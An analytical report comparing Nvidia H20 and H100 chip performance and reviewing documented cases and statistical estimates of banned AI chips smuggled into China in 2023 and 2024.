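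The H20 might perform better than its arithmetic speed suggests, partly because of its memory. *Whack-a-Chip* argues that memory is often the tightest limit in training a large model, because splitting a model across chips adds traffic between them. The H20 has 96 GB against the H100's usual 80, so each chip can hold a larger piece. But the paper overstates the H20's performance when it rates it at three-quarters of the H100's. That figure comes from a hardware news site, and the datasheets rule it out for jobs that depend on arithmetic speed.

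### The same sum with memory bandwidth

An H20 reads its memory at 4.0 TB per second and an H100 at 3.35, so by this measure an H20 equals 1.19 H100s. ByteDance and Tencent's 460,000 H20s are then equivalent to 549,000 H100s, and all the H20s sold in China are equivalent to 1.15 million. The 1.2 million American Hoppers are 2.2 times the ByteDance and Tencent total and 1.04 times the total for the whole country.

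Those figures treat all of the American firms' Hopper chips as H100s, but some were H200s, which read memory at 4.8 TB per second. Nvidia never published the split, but Epoch AI cites an analyst who expected H200s to make up most Hopper sales from the second half of 2024. H200s would then be roughly a third of the year's total.

| H200s among the American firms' purchases | Lead over ByteDance and Tencent | Lead over all of China |
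|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| One third | 2.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| All | 3.1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The near parity in memory bandwidth on the right is between five American companies and all of China. Buyers outside China as a group still had at least 2.3 times the memory bandwidth that China bought. With the same H20s counted, China is 8 times behind the American firms in arithmetic performance but roughly level with them in memory bandwidth.

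Memory capacity matters as well as memory bandwidth. IFP says that a 70-billion-parameter model fills most of an H100, leaving little room for records of users' conversations, which limits how many people the chip can serve at once. At one byte per parameter, such a model leaves 10 GB free on an H100, 26 GB on an H20 and 71 GB on an H200. For models of about that size, comparing memory bandwidth alone therefore understates the H20's advantage over the H100 and the H200's advantage over both.

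### Which ratio suits which job

The arithmetic ratio applies to training, for the reasons the V3 and Hunyuan-Large runs illustrate. It also applies to the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's prompt.

The memory ratio suits the second stage, when the chip generates the answer. DeepSeek found that memory access was the bottleneck in this stage when it served V3 on H800s. It runs the two stages on separate groups of chips, with at least 32 for reading prompts and at least 320 for generating answers. A firm that owned both H800s and H20s could similarly use the H800s to read prompts and the H20s to generate answers.

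The network between servers also limits writing speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would cap a model like V3 at about 67 tokens per second for each user, even if the chips did their own work instantly. H20s and H100s on the same network would face the same cap, so the H100's faster arithmetic doesn't help where the network is the limit.

Training and inference have also become harder to separate. Developers now use models to write practice data for other models, and in reinforcement learning a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from their scores. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues from this that US rules concentrated on training hardware and overlooked chips that are good at inference. The argument is stronger for 2025 than for 2024. DeepSeek used only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%, for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.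 For models trained in 2024, the arithmetic ratio is still the one to use.

Combining the two measures into one number requires a guess about how firms divide their chips' time. IFP quotes an estimate by Jensen Huang that inference took 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips in early 2024. Suppose an H100 spends 60% of its time on training and 40% on writing answers. An H20 needs 6.69 times as long for the training and 0.84 times as long for the answers:

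0.6 × 6.69 + 0.4 × 0.84 = 4.35

An H20 would take 4.35 times as long as an H100 to do the same work, so it counts as 0.23 of an H100. On that basis, the five American firms lead ByteDance and Tencent by 11 to 1 and all of China by 5 to 1. This slightly understates the Chinese firms' position, because they could keep their H800s for training and use H20s for inference.

### What a total hides

Any performance-weighted total treats many weak chips as equal to fewer strong ones. Huang has publicly defended that view, asking why China can't simply use four or ten times as many chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this by comparing two imaginary countries that each own two million H100-equivalents. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest kind in a few tightly linked data centres. The other has about 7 million, nearly all older or weaker,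 including H20s. ChinaTalk argues that only the first country could train the next generation of models.

Part of ChinaTalk's case doesn't apply to Hopper chips. ChinaTalk points out that newer chips can work with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, but no Hopper chip can. It also says that weak chips are short of memory bandwidth, but the H20 has plenty.

Its argument about networks does apply. Eight H100s fit in one server and exchange data over links that carry 450 GB per second in each direction. Matching their arithmetic speed takes 54 H20s, which fill seven servers, and the network between servers carries about 50 GB per second for each chip. Data that would have stayed inside one server has to cross a connection about a ninth as fast. DeepSeek's software techniques would recover some of that loss, as they did for the H800, but engineers would have to coordinate nearly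 seven times as many chips.

Larger clusters also need more expensive networks. Zhao and colleagues describe a two-layer network that can connect up to 16,384 chips, though DeepSeek installed only just over 2,000 on it "due to policy and regulatory constraints". If the network were filled with H20s, their combined computing power would equal that of about 2,450 H800s, slightly more than the cluster that trained V3. Connecting more than 16,384 chips would require a third layer of switches, which Zhao and colleagues estimate would raise the cost of the network from about $4,400 to about $7,500 per chip. An H20 sold for around $12,000.

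## How did banned chips reach China?

Most smuggled chips in the known cases began as ordinary sales. A company outside China bought servers from an American manufacturer, promised to use them itself, and sent them on to China, where dealers could sell them openly. The largest case in US courts involves up to $2.5 billion of servers. Chinese universities have also bought banned chips two or three at a time. Many chips in the biggest cases were Blackwells, the generation after Hopper, so only part of this trade adds to China's Hopper purchases in 2023 and 2024.

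### Where the lawful chain breaks

Nvidia supplies chips to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers. Fortune (2025), reporting on a Singapore fraud case, explains that these companies sell the servers to data centre operators around the world, either directly or through intermediaries. A chip can change hands several times before it is used.

US rules require a licence to send a restricted chip to China or Hong Kong, even if the chip has already left the United States. In 2023 and 2024 they did not require one for Malaysia or Singapore, so an American server maker could lawfully ship servers with H100s to Kuala Lumpur. Re-exporting those servers to China without a licence broke the rules. To get the servers, the buyer usually had to lie to the maker about who would use them. The US government narrowed this gap in November 2026 by adding licence requirements for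 Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) divides smuggling into diversion, which takes a chip out of the lawful supply chain, and resale, which delivers it to a buyer in China. Neither happens when a Chinese firm rents chips that stay abroad, which US rules generally allowed. Smuggling and renting can look alike in shipping records. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reports that the California server maker Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The servers reportedly ended up serving ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers, which would not be smuggling if the machines stayed in Southeast Asia.

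### Front companies that buy from server makers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant.

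Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which court papers call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. Company-1 and the defendants gave the manufacturer false documents that named Company-1 as the end user.

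The $2.5 billion in most headlines is the value of everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specify a much smaller amount, about $510 million of servers that they say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. But they also allege that most of Company-1's orders ended up there, and that it could not have stored or used so many servers itself. Epoch AI therefore assumes $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers were diverted.

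To prepare for inspections, the defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas of the servers in a warehouse that Company-1 rented, where the manufacturer carried out an audit in August 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and a surveillance camera recorded the two using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

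Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is very strong evidence that the scheme existed. The charges against Liaw and Chang are still unproven. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

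The scheme began around October 2023. The indictment names the H100, the H200 and the B200, a Blackwell chip. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the spring 2025 shipments included H200s and B200s. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion, half of them B200s. That leaves at most about 40,000 Hoppers, and how many of those were shipped in 2024 is unclear.

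In a smaller case that fits the Hopper period better, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California company called EarthMade Computer, on 1 October 2026 and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. Khaleej Times' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of $300 million* (2026) reports that the shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Lui is charged with conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering, and has not yet been tried.

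Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in one transaction, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. That is about $281,000 per server, or $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. These were probably H100 servers, since the price per chip is a little above the 2024 price of an H100. At the same price, $300 million would have bought around 1,070 servers and 8,500 chips. Kovar also reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024, which suggests that much of the trade took place that year.

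In February 2025, Singapore police arrested three men and accused them of false representation over shipments of Nvidia technology to Malaysia. The shipments may then have gone on to China. A minister described the case as a domestic fraud investigation that began with an anonymous tip and was not based on US export controls. Two entries in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, together worth $390 million, are probably part of this case: about 10,000 H100s linked to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, and about 5,600 linked to a man named Li Ming. If so, nearly all of those chips must have moved by the end of 2024.

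Other American cases are much smaller. Epoch AI infers that 1,776 H100s reached China from a plea deal centred on the company Hao Global in Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation. It also lists about 1,600 H100s for ALX Solutions and 400 A100s for Janford Realtor, a front company with the name of an estate agency. Those 400 older chips have the combined computing power of 126 H100s.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) traces the use of shell companies and false paperwork across four federal cases. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the government charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a joint statement on the Department of Justice website (2026).

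### A cloud firm with fewer chips than it imported

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centres in Southeast Asia. It began as part of a Chinese gaming business, according to Tom's Hardware, and opened under its present name in 2023. From then until November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, by Bloomberg's count from customs records. When Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000.

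The 50,000 missing chips are the main, though indirect, evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware. Some could have been in storage, awaiting installation, or in buildings that Nvidia's staff did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have gone to China. But most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report, according to a summary by Crypto News Navigator, and that is a long time to leave expensive chips unused.

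We can also learn little about Hopper from the gap. More than half the imported chips were Blackwells, so at most 68,000 were older chips, fewer than the 86,000 in Nvidia's inventory. Yet Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwells. Either the visits covered only some sites or the customs records missed some shipments. Either way, most or all of the missing chips were Blackwells. Epoch AI assumes 80%, which would leave about 10,000 Hoppers.

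Nobody has announced charges against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Commerce agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean officers and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation, and in late November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed to a trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is investigating internally. It appears to be a different company from Company-1 in the Supermicro case.

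### Small sellers and open advertising

Once a banned chip is inside China, selling it is legal, and China has no reason to enforce US export rules. The risk falls on whoever lied to the manufacturer or moved the chips across the border. A dealer in Shenzhen can list H100s on an online marketplace like any other computer part. Journalists found dealers through their advertisements.

In July 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on Chinese marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many said they could get dozens of chips a month. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Both sets of figures depend on the sellers' word, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate their stock. Some shops may also have been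 offering the same chips.

Epoch AI's list includes a few larger deals that brokers described to reporters:

- A broker calling himself William arranged an order of about 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.
- One known as Mike handled about 4,800 chips, which cost about $180 million from the manufacturer and $230 million on resale.
- A third, Leslie Zhou, handled about 2,000 chips, which sold for $103 million, roughly double the manufacturer's price.

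These deals are hard to group with either the small shops or the front companies, because the brokers both got the chips out of the lawful supply chain and found the buyers.

Chinese state bodies publish many of their purchases. These records are a second source of evidence, and they don't rely on a seller's claims. C4ADS, a research organisation that tracks illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for the 2024 New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. It also found a Vietnamese company that apparently imported servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing.

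C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the price of one of Lui's servers. At his price per chip, the 50 shipments would have held about 380 chips.

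These totals are far smaller than those in the criminal cases. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so its results show that the route exists but give only a very low minimum for its size. Costello (2026) searched more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records for *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* and found 374 companies involved in such purchases.

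Some of the chips in these records may have entered China lawfully, since Costello's records include H800s and A800s. An H100 is stronger evidence of smuggling because it was never on general sale there. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September 2026 for 769,800 yuan, about $36,000 each, according to the Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, published in The Straits Times. The university in that headline, Northwestern Polytechnical, paid about $61,500 each for two H200s. Washington had begun to approve some H200 exports by then, but the university is on a US blacklist that makes approval very unlikely.

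### Which cases moved Hopper chips in 2023 or 2024?

| Case | Period | Chips and amount | Legal status, December 2026 | Hopper chips moved in 2023–24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro and Company-1 | About October 2023 to 2025 | H100, H200 and B200; $2.5 billion bought, most of it allegedly sent to China | One guilty plea, two defendants with charges unproven | Yes, but the number is unknown |
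| EarthMade (Lui) | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million of servers, probably with H100s | Charged | Probably all, about 8,500 |
| Aperia and Li Ming | Before February 2025 | About 15,600 H100s | Three men accused of fraud in Singapore | Probably nearly all |
| Hao Global | 2024 to 2025 | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal | Some or all |
| Janford Realtor | 2024 to 2025 | 400 A100s | Alleged | No |
| Megaspeed | 2023 to 2025 | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for, mostly Blackwells | Under criminal investigation | Possibly some |
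| Shipments traced by C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | $13.4 million of restricted chips | Trade records only | Probably some |
| Taiwan network | Before May 2026 | 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million | Nine people charged | No |

The periods for Hao Global and Janford come from Epoch AI's database, which covers 2024 and 2025. The cases that clearly involve Hopper chips in 2023 or 2024 are worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, well below the headline figures for Supermicro and Megaspeed. But Epoch AI thinks most smuggling probably goes undetected.

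### Nvidia's account of its checks

Nvidia long argued that large-scale smuggling was implausible. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He told members of Congress that the systems were too large to move easily between countries, and that nobody would risk losing access to Nvidia's parts and repairs. He told reporters that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. Singapore's police had arrested the three men in the fraud case before he made these remarks.

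The argument about weight is also weak, because it describes a full rack of Blackwells, and an eight-chip Hopper server is much easier to ship. Even Blackwell servers can be moved. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the 74 servers in the table, and one defendant had texted to ask for a driver with a forklift. Taiwan's coast guard seized another 56 servers in May, according to *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. Nvidia says it investigated and found no sign that its employee knew of the diversion.

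Nvidia's checks focus on the buyer. In spring 2025 four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the company looked at whether a customer had enough electricity to run the chips, where it was incorporated, who backed it and whether it had Chinese owners. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, adds that buyers of high-end servers must certify how and where they will use them and accept in-person inspections. A front company with a suitable warehouse and clean ownership papers could meet many of these requirements. William's $120 million order was big enough that Nvidia staff visited to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

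Megaspeed is the hardest case for Nvidia to explain. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 but disclosed this only in November 2026. When the New York Times reported on Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion*. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware, most of it listed as Blackwell, reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department permitted shipments to Megaspeed, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, says the block "remains in place". These answers don't explain why a customer on the list kept receiving servers, whether from Nvidia or through third parties.

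Daniel Newman, who runs the analysis firm Futurum Group, put part of the blame on the government. He told the New York Times that Nvidia was making its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators should state exactly what they want. In 2024, before the prosecutions began, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, as The Information reported that December. But only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance.

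After Lui's arrest, a spokesperson called smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically", as quoted in Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. Two months later, Nvidia said it would appoint a chief compliance officer and require buyers outside the United States to run software that locates their AI servers.

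## How many banned chips were smuggled in 2023 and 2024?

Every total for smuggled chips is an estimate built from court cases, press reports and sellers' remarks. The best guess for 2023 is between a few hundred and a few thousand chips. The two main estimates for 2024 are about 140,000 and 169,000 chips, of which roughly 90,000 to 140,000 were Hoppers. The uncertainty is very large, with a 90% interval of 17,000 to 772,000 chips around the lower estimate.

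### 2023: a small trade

The 2023 guess comes from *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published on 24 October 2023 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It put the number of restricted chips likely to reach China that year in the hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands. This was based on little more than reports from Shenzhen's electronics markets and a social media video of someone who seemed to have four H100s. CNAS thought independent traders were doing most of the smuggling and saw little sign of state-backed networks. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also describes a limited trade, but one of the CNAS authors works at IAPS, so the two papers are hardly independent.

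The numbers are small mainly because Chinese firms could lawfully buy the H800 until October 2023, and a smuggled H100 offered them little except faster links. Nvidia also would not service a cluster of smuggled chips, according to ChinaTalk. But lawful supply was tight. CNAS reported that prices had risen sharply and that new orders for the permitted chips would take more than half a year to arrive, which gave some buyers a reason to consider smuggled ones.

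Most of the smuggling that journalists found in 2023 involved batches of tens of A100s, chips from the generation before Hopper. Grunewald and Fist (2025) add in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that Chinese companies could have stockpiled A100s before the first export rule of October 2022. Some of the chips in those reports may therefore have entered China lawfully.

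Later cases suggest the true 2023 figure is at the upper end of CNAS's guess or somewhat above it. CNAS made its guess with ten weeks of the year left and could not have known about these cases. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023. In the case against Greg Lui, payments from January to October 2024 account for $176 million of the $300 million. The remaining $124 million or so, from other months, would cover 3,500 chips at his price, and some of those probably moved in 2023. Even several thousand smuggled chips would be few compared with the 116,000 H800s Nvidia sold in China that year.

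### Why the estimates jump in 2024

Smuggling became much more attractive after the October 2023 rule ended sales of the H800. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the best banned chip was then about seven times as good for training as the best legal one. More chips were also available to smuggle, because Nvidia sold three times as many full-strength Hoppers outside China in 2024 as in 2023.

In 2023, CNAS expected smuggling to grow. It estimated that smugglers making a concerted effort could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, with a median of 12,500 for 2024. In June 2025, CNAS published a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, about eleven times as high.

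They raised it mainly because of what journalists had found in the meantime. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, and the founder of a Chinese start-up had estimated that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites themselves and found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for whole servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers on one of the sites gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. Applied to every listing, those averages give:

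57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This matches the founder's figure but does little to confirm it, because few sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and two sellers may have been offering the same chips. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and use it mostly as a sign that a market existed.

### Multiplying sellers by sales

Evidence like this can be turned into a yearly total in two ways. One multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The other scales up the known cases of chips leaving the lawful supply chain to allow for undetected ones. Every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a buyer, so the two methods should give about the same answer. Epoch AI uses both, while Grunewald and Fist rely mostly on counting sellers.

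These models are all Monte Carlo simulations. The analyst gives each unknown a range of plausible values. A computer then picks a random value from each range, works out the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the interval covers the central 90% of results.

Grunewald and Fist started from the roughly 70 sellers that The Wall Street Journal found in July 2024. They assumed that the true number could be half or double that and settled on a 90% interval of 38 to 150. They also assumed that the average seller sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Epoch AI uses both ranges for 2024 but corrects for buyers who arrange their own imports without a seller. It estimates that 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%.

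Since these ranges are so lopsided, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the lowest value times the highest. That is about 75.5 for sellers and 1,565 for yearly sales. The total is then:

75.5 × 1,565 / 0.82 = 144,000 chips

The number of chips sold per seller is the weakest part of the estimate. Grunewald and Fist's tally of news reports gives an average of about 200 a year, which they use as the bottom of their range. That figure lowers the total to about 19,000 chips. They set the top of the range far higher because journalists had also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the largest dealers have the most reason to avoid the press. That reasoning is sound, but it means that most of the estimated 144,000 chips come from sales nobody has observed.

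A few very large dealers would also pull the average well above the midpoint. If each seller's yearly sales follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a ratio scale), as Epoch AI assumes for the number of sellers, the mean is about 2,700 chips per seller and the total would be nearly 250,000. The more accurate figure depends on whether sellers' volumes rise and fall together or vary independently, and Epoch AI assumes a mixture of the two.

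Grunewald and Fist's model has a second smuggling route, in which a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips in bulk and sends some of them to China. They allow for one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The middle of those ranges gives about 70,000 chips. But they give only a 20% chance that smugglers used this route at scale in 2024, so it adds little to their median.

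That probability now looks too low, because the Supermicro scheme, allegedly running by 2024, relied on bulk orders by a single Southeast Asian firm, much as Grunewald and Fist described.

### Scaling up the known cases

Epoch AI's other method begins with a list of publicly alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025. It leaves out attempts known to have failed, reduces the rest to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and divides by the share of all smuggling that the authorities and the press are likely to have found:

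total = alleged chips × share that really reached China / detection rate

Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the allegations is 80%, and its median for the detection rate is 25%. It also applies separate discounts to doubtful cases. The list is easiest to follow for Hoppers, because seven of its entries, all apart from Supermicro and Megaspeed, consist of H100s. They add up to about 28,000 chips, and most of them seem to have moved in 2024. On Epoch AI's median assumptions, they imply:

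28,000 × 0.80 / 0.25 = 90,000 chips

This total leaves out the Hoppers in the Supermicro case, which number at most about 40,000 over two years. If 20,000 of those reached China in 2024, which is a guess, the total would rise to about 154,000, slightly above the roughly 140,000 Hoppers that Epoch AI's full model implies for the year.

Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate on estimates for other hidden crimes, not on data about chip smuggling. By those estimates, authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects them to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in the paperwork. Its report gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

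There are reasons to doubt that the detection rate was high in 2024. According to Grunewald and Fist, the Bureau of Industry and Security spent about $55 million on export enforcement that year and had one officer to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Cases from the period are also still coming to light. Lui's arrest, five months after Epoch AI published its list, added perhaps 8,500 Hoppers from 2023 and 2024 to the 28,000 already counted, a 30% increase. If the detection rate had been 80%, only about 5,600 chips would have remained undetected beyond those 28,000, allowing for exaggeration, so the upper end of the interval is now hard to defend.

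### The 2024 estimates side by side

| Estimate for 2024 | Chips | 90% interval | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 17,500 to 780,000 | 140,000 | not given separately |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |

The first row shows Epoch AI's figures for the CNAS model, so the median is slightly below the published 140,000. For 2024, ChinaTalk used the CNAS chip count instead of making its own estimate. It assumed every chip was an H100 or H200, reasoning that smugglers would not smuggle anything slower.

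Epoch AI's chip count is about 24% above the CNAS one, but its figure for computing power is 54% higher. The extra gap comes from the types of chip that each model contains. In the CNAS model about 67% of the chips are Hoppers and the rest are A100s, while in Epoch AI's model about 83% are Hoppers. An A100 counts as 0.315 of an H100, so the average smuggled chip is worth:

- CNAS: 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.315 = 0.77 of an H100
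- Epoch AI: 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.315 = 0.88 of an H100

Multiplying these by the chip counts gives about 105,000 and 149,000 H100-equivalents. The first is close to the published 103,000, but the second is 10,000 below Epoch AI's 159,000, perhaps because the product of medians from a simulation can differ from the median of the product.

Epoch AI's share is more believable. The alleged smuggling cases it lists, again excluding Supermicro and Megaspeed, involve about 28,000 H100s and fewer than 500 A100s. Small dealers probably sold more A100s than this suggests, because prosecutors and journalists tend to notice expensive chips, but a third of all smuggled chips seems too high a share for a chip Nvidia had already replaced. Applying each share to its own chip count gives about 91,000 smuggled Hoppers under the CNAS model and 140,000 under Epoch AI's.

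The agreement between the three sources is weaker evidence than it looks because they share data. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for sellers and sales from CNAS. Only Epoch AI's list of diversions is separate, and it still shares three large deals, totaling about 9,200 chips, with the evidence on sellers.

This overlap also means that Epoch AI's narrower interval for 2024, 66,000 to 440,000 chips, should probably be wider. Each run of the simulation averages the results of the two methods, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. Averaging narrows the spread, which is appropriate when the methods' errors are unrelated. Here the errors are partly shared, because both methods rely on the same few investigations and on guesses about how much those investigations missed.

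Epoch AI also estimates when its 2024 total of 169,000 chips reached China, assuming that arrivals followed H100 production with a delay of one quarter. On that assumption, about 18% arrived in the first quarter and 33% in the last, and around 100,000 arrived in the second half of the year.

### The 660,000 figure covers a different period

Epoch AI's best-known estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This total is not comparable to the number of Hoppers that cloud firms bought in 2024, because nearly three quarters of it, a median of 480,000 H100-equivalents, was smuggled in 2025.

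Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. The most common Blackwell, the B200, does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100. As a result, the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 count as 480,000 H100-equivalents, whereas the 2024 count in H100-equivalents was slightly lower than the number of chips. This report uses 159,000 for 2024.

ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents has the same problem. It is the sum of 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025.

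For the longer period, Epoch AI estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents from known diversions and 700,000 from sellers. It attributes the higher seller total to the long upper tail that results from multiplying two very uncertain numbers. The combined estimate is closer to the seller total, even though the diversion method has more weight, because both sets of results include a few extremely high values and averaging the two sets pulls the median upwards.

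### What US officials and Nvidia have said

The US government's public figures started far below the researchers' estimates and have since moved towards them. In July 2025, US officials estimated that there were about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to Invezz (2025). The three big broker deals and the Singapore fraud case, all public by then, already involved about 24,800 H100s. Some of those chips may not have reached China, but the officials' estimate still implied that journalists and police had found nearly all the smuggled chips.

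The 25,000 figure often appears beside another from the same period, 115,000. The Decoder, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that planned data centres in Xinjiang were counting on more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. That is the number the builders hoped to get, so it does not show how many chips were in China.

*NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by October 2026 US officials had changed their minds and thought China had smuggled at least 115,000 restricted chips. This number matches the Xinjiang plans, so officials may have revised their view of whether China could fill those data centres instead of making a new count. The figure is a minimum and covers a longer period than 2024, so it can't confirm any estimate for that year. It is far below Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips through 2025, but compatible with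 it.

In November 2026, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton confirmed on television that restricted US AI chips had reached China but did not say how many, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Intelligence Chief Acknowledges Restricted US AI Chips Reached China*.

Nvidia treated smuggling as negligible for years, but Jensen Huang has backed away from his 2025 denials. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that House members questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, and that he mostly replied that he did not know or could not recall. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that two days later he conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track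 and said that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips, but he did not say how many had been smuggled.

Smuggled chips were a small share of Nvidia's sales in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of 140,000 smuggled Hoppers is about 5% of the 2.67 million that Nvidia sold outside China, and the CNAS estimate of 91,000 is about 3%. Smuggling on that scale would be easy to overlook in Nvidia's accounts. But a small share of Nvidia's output can be a large number of chips for China, so the company's sales figures are not evidence against the estimates.

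One recent report could raise the estimates. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reporting by The Information that former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China. The Information's sources were two people who know her. If the report is right, one network moved half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Grunewald notes that nobody knows how much these chips overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases. His account of the report also doesn't include the years or chip models, so none of the 240,000 can safely be counted in a 2024 total.

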